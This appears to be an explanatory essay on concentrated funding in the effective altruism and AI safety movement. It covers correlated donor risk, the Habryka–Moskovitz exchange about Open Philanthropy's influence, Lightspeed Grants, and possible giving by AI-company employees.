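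Having many donors also protects a grantee much less if they all follow the same grant-maker's advice. Suppose a career-advising group has ten equal donors, each with a 5% chance of leaving in any year. If they decide independently, at least one will leave in 40% of years, but the chance of losing half the budget or more in a given year is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten follow one grant-maker, and it has a 5% chance each year of no longer recommending the group, the annual risk of losing the whole budget is 5%, the same as with a single donor.

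Habryka argued in 2024 that a large new donor should hire some of Open Philanthropy's staff and set up separately, because he thought the staff would otherwise keep worrying about what Moskovitz would think. Moskovitz replied that his power came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control, and offered to leave the board. Another commenter pointed out that think tanks often begin with one backer and gradually earn a reputation of their own.

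Open Philanthropy had earlier declined to pay for the development of Lightspeed Grants, a programme Habryka built so that more donors could fund the field besides Jaan Tallinn, its other main individual donor. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy also discouraged him from working on it. One forum member thought it natural for Tallinn to pay, since he would benefit from the programme. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that the staff might have dissuaded Habryka, and took much of the responsibility for the movement's lost time. When FTX appeared, he had thought that more donors were finally coming.

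Habryka has since become a competitor. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (Chen), he discusses plans for a better platform for AI safety funding, and *Oliver Habryka interview good discourse needs leadership* describes his project to reform grant-making at $35 million a quarter. If all of that went to grants, it would total $140 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025. This would be the most independent new source so far, since few people have disagreed with Coefficient Giving more openly than Habryka. His own organisation was in a weaker position, and in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (Habryka, 2025) he asked the public for about $2 million to get it through the following year.

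Much larger sums may come from the staff of AI companies. One writer on the movement's forum estimated that over $37 billion from Anthropic and OpenAI could become available to charities within about a year, and advised charities to win over the evaluators these employees already trust. The figure is a guess at what people might give, and Coefficient Giving may well be one of those evaluators. Late in 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 43% chance that another donor as large as Good Ventures was in 2020 would appear in the movement in 2026.

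Relying on hundreds of newly rich engineers would be much better than relying on one couple, because the engineers could disagree with one another. But their fortunes would all depend on the price of AI shares, and many would still work for the companies that made them rich. 80,000 Hours has kept its blunt job-board warning about those companies even though Moskovitz invested in one of them, but it might find the warning harder to keep if the engineers paid its salaries.
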